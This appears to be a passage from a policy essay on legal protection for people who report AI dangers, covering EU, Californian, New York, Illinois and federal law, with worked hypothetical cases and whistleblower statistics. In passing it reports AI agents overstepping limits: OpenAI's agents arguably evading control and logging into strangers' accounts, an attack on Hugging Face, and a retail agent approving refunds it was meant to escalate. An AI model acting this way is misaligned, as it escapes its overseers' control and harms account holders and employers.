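A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Kodama and Chen explain that employees can rely on it if EU law governs their contracts, so an engineer hired in San Francisco generally cannot. It also protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation through their own work. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months.

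The directive protects staff only when they report a suspected breach of the law, but that is less of an obstacle than it would be in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating it.

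Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, have gone further. They promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds, even if it does not reveal a breach. The promise explicitly rules out "negative evaluations" and hostile work environments, the kind of penalty that dissenters in other industries describe. It is unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise in court or could only ask the European Commission to act on it.

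The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. The tool opened in November 2025, about nine months before the directive's protection began to cover reports of AI Act breaches.

### Authority for human overseers

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Under Article 14, the systems must be designed so that these people can override their output and halt them with a stop button or something similar. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

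This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring companies to give someone the authority to stop an AI system. But the Act does not specify whether an overseer may stop a system without asking a manager, and Article 26 has no separate rule against penalising an overseer who does. A company could comply on paper by appointing someone who knows that their manager would disapprove if they stopped the system.

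The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to new start dates of 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the duty does not yet bind anyone.

It also would not have covered most of the systems in the earlier cases. OpenAI's agents were being trained and tested, not used for a high-risk purpose. Reclaiming welfare payments is on the high-risk list, but Robodebt's averaging probably would not count as AI.

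### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's older whistleblower law is more important to staff. It protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger involves fewer than 50 victims and no breach of law.

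Illinois has protected employees who report such dangers in any industry since January 2025. Its new AI law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could find problems that no employee has reported.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a serious danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Successful claimants could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

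### A member of the OpenAI team in May 2026

Suppose a member of the team that noticed OpenAI's agents using the internet and a message board in late May had told a manager, then received a poor appraisal. OpenAI is a frontier developer, and SB 53 protects reports to managers. This person would probably be a covered employee if their job included managing the risk of losing control of a model.

The case would probably depend on the size of the danger. The agents were arguably evading OpenAI's control, which is one of the three kinds of conduct the law covers. But the employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that this posed a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent asking other agents for a missing file does little to suggest a danger that large. The employee could argue that a persistent hacking model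 with internet access might do that much damage, and a court might agree. No court has ruled on how much evidence an employee needs.

Employees might be better protected if they report a breach of law. An employee who learned that agents were logging in to strangers' accounts, for example, could suspect a computer crime. Computer crime laws generally concern people who act knowingly, and it is unsettled how they apply to a company whose agent breaks in without instructions. But the employee would need only reasonable cause to suspect a violation, not proof.

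Even the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called it a mistake for California to adopt this narrower measure after the governor vetoed his earlier bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. California sued OpenAI over its agents on 16 November under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). If the court accepts those claims, staff who report similar behaviour in future will find it easier to argue that they reported a breach of the law.

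The anonymous channel might have helped more than a lawsuit. If an employee had used it on 26 May and the concern had qualified, they would have been due an update by about 26 June, the day before the on-call staff looked into the alert. Whoever prepared that update might have asked what had happened to the message board.

### A researcher dismissed after contact with an outside evaluator

Whether the law protects a researcher who loses their job after sharing information depends on who received it. An organisation such as METR is not a government body, and its staff are not the researcher's managers or colleagues. Discussing OpenAI's October dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that disclosures to outside safety groups are "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He did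 not take a position on whether the dismissals were right.

Giving an evaluator a desk and a login would not change this, because both SB 53 and the general law refer to a fellow employee with authority to investigate. The company's invitation to the evaluator would not be enough either, although the researcher could cite it as evidence that they had followed instructions. No court has ruled on a case involving an embedded assessor.

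The researcher might still have a claim if they had previously made a protected report about the same problem, such as telling their manager that the company was breaching its safety framework. If a court found that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company could defeat the claim only by proving that it would have dismissed the researcher for the contact with METR even if they had never made the report.

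Talking to state investigators would have been much safer. California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week that the company dismissed the three researchers. The general law protects employees who give information to such an inquiry if they have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a breach of law. Talking to members of Congress would have been riskier because, according to LawAI, they may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

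### An office worker whose company's agent issues refunds

A customer service worker at a Californian furniture retailer might notice that the company's AI agent has been approving refunds it was supposed to pass to a supervisor. If the worker reports this, the manager who championed the agent might cut the worker's hours.

SB 53 does not apply, because the retailer uses a model but has not trained one with anything like 10²⁶ calculations. The general law protects the worker only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the refunds broke a law. If the agent only refunded too much of the company's own money, it broke an internal rule and the worker probably has no claim. The worker would have a much stronger claim if the agent was charging refunds to the wrong customers' cards, or if the manager was hiding the losses from the company's lenders.

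Most everyday overreach probably resembles the generous refunds example. An employee who reports it depends almost entirely on the employer's own rules for protection, and would still do so even if California lowered SB 53's threshold to a single death.

### What happened to 30 well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some of the few figures on what happens to people who blow the whistle. It examines 30 cases drawn at random from Wikipedia's list of whistleblowers and a list kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

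Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57% to 67% faced retaliation, and 20% to 30% were unjustly dismissed. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. The figures are ranges because the public record has gaps. For example, 17 people definitely faced retaliation, and the count rises to 20 if every unclear case is included.

The figures cannot be a general rate of retaliation, because punishment makes a good news story and punished employees are therefore more likely to appear on such lists. For example, if 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 100 of them are punished, the true rate is 10%. But if 10 of those 100 become well known, compared with only 9 of the other 900, a study of all 19 famous cases would find a rate of 53%. Choosing cases at random from the list would not help, because the list is already skewed.

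Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias towards famous cases. They also say that their sample contains only successful reports, leaving out people who reported without effect or never reported. Some of those people may have fared worse than the famous ones, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. The sample is also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 73%.

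The study is more useful on how people report. Half of these whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually told an outsider. Beri and Baker note that another study, which did not rely on famous cases, found the same shift from internal to external reporting. A company that responds well to the first report therefore has a good chance of keeping the matter internal.

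### Should the law protect warnings when nobody has broken it?

The main argument for protecting warnings about conduct that may not be illegal is that AI employees often see a danger before legislators have written a rule about it. The people who understood what OpenAI's agents were doing in the summer of 2026 could more easily have described an alarming pattern than named a statute it violated. If a law protects only reports of illegality, employees must wait for protection until the harm is serious enough to be a crime. Such a law also favours employees who can afford a lawyer to find a suitable violation.

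Companies have good reason to worry that whistleblower reports will expose their secrets. A report might describe an unreleased model's design or an unrepaired security flaw, and a government office that collects such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends balancing trade secrets against public safety, but warns that companies can use broad confidentiality agreements to neutralise a whistleblower law unless the law overrides them. SB 53 overrides such agreements for protected reports. It also exempts those reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. These rules do more to keep the reports from being published than to keep hackers from stealing them.

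The secrecy argument is much stronger against protecting disclosures to journalists or private groups, which have no such duties. Even Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosures in the United States, because it would be unprecedented there. The EU directive protects such disclosures in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on a report.

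Unfounded reports also take time to review. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, according to figures in Beri and Baker. Many of the other tips may have been true but too minor or too late to earn an award. Staff still had to read them all, and critics say the office that handles them has only 30 to 50 people. Warnings about AI could be harder to sort than tips about fraud, because competent researchers disagree about which systems are dangerous. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might also file a warning for protection.

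The reasonable cause standard excludes some of these reports, and an employer can still dismiss someone for unrelated reasons if it has good evidence. SB 53's threshold of 50 victims is a poor additional filter because it excludes careful people who can't honestly put a number on the danger, but not reckless people who claim that thousands could die. New York's standard requires a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which an employee can observe and describe. I would adopt it for reports to managers and to government, and extend it to contractors. I would not extend it to reports to the press or to private evaluators, whose contracts with a company can protect the staff who talk to them.

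Wider protection would achieve little if nobody acted on the reports. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 also sets no deadline for either office to reply to an employee. An engineer could report a system as the law provides and keep their job, but the system might still keep running.
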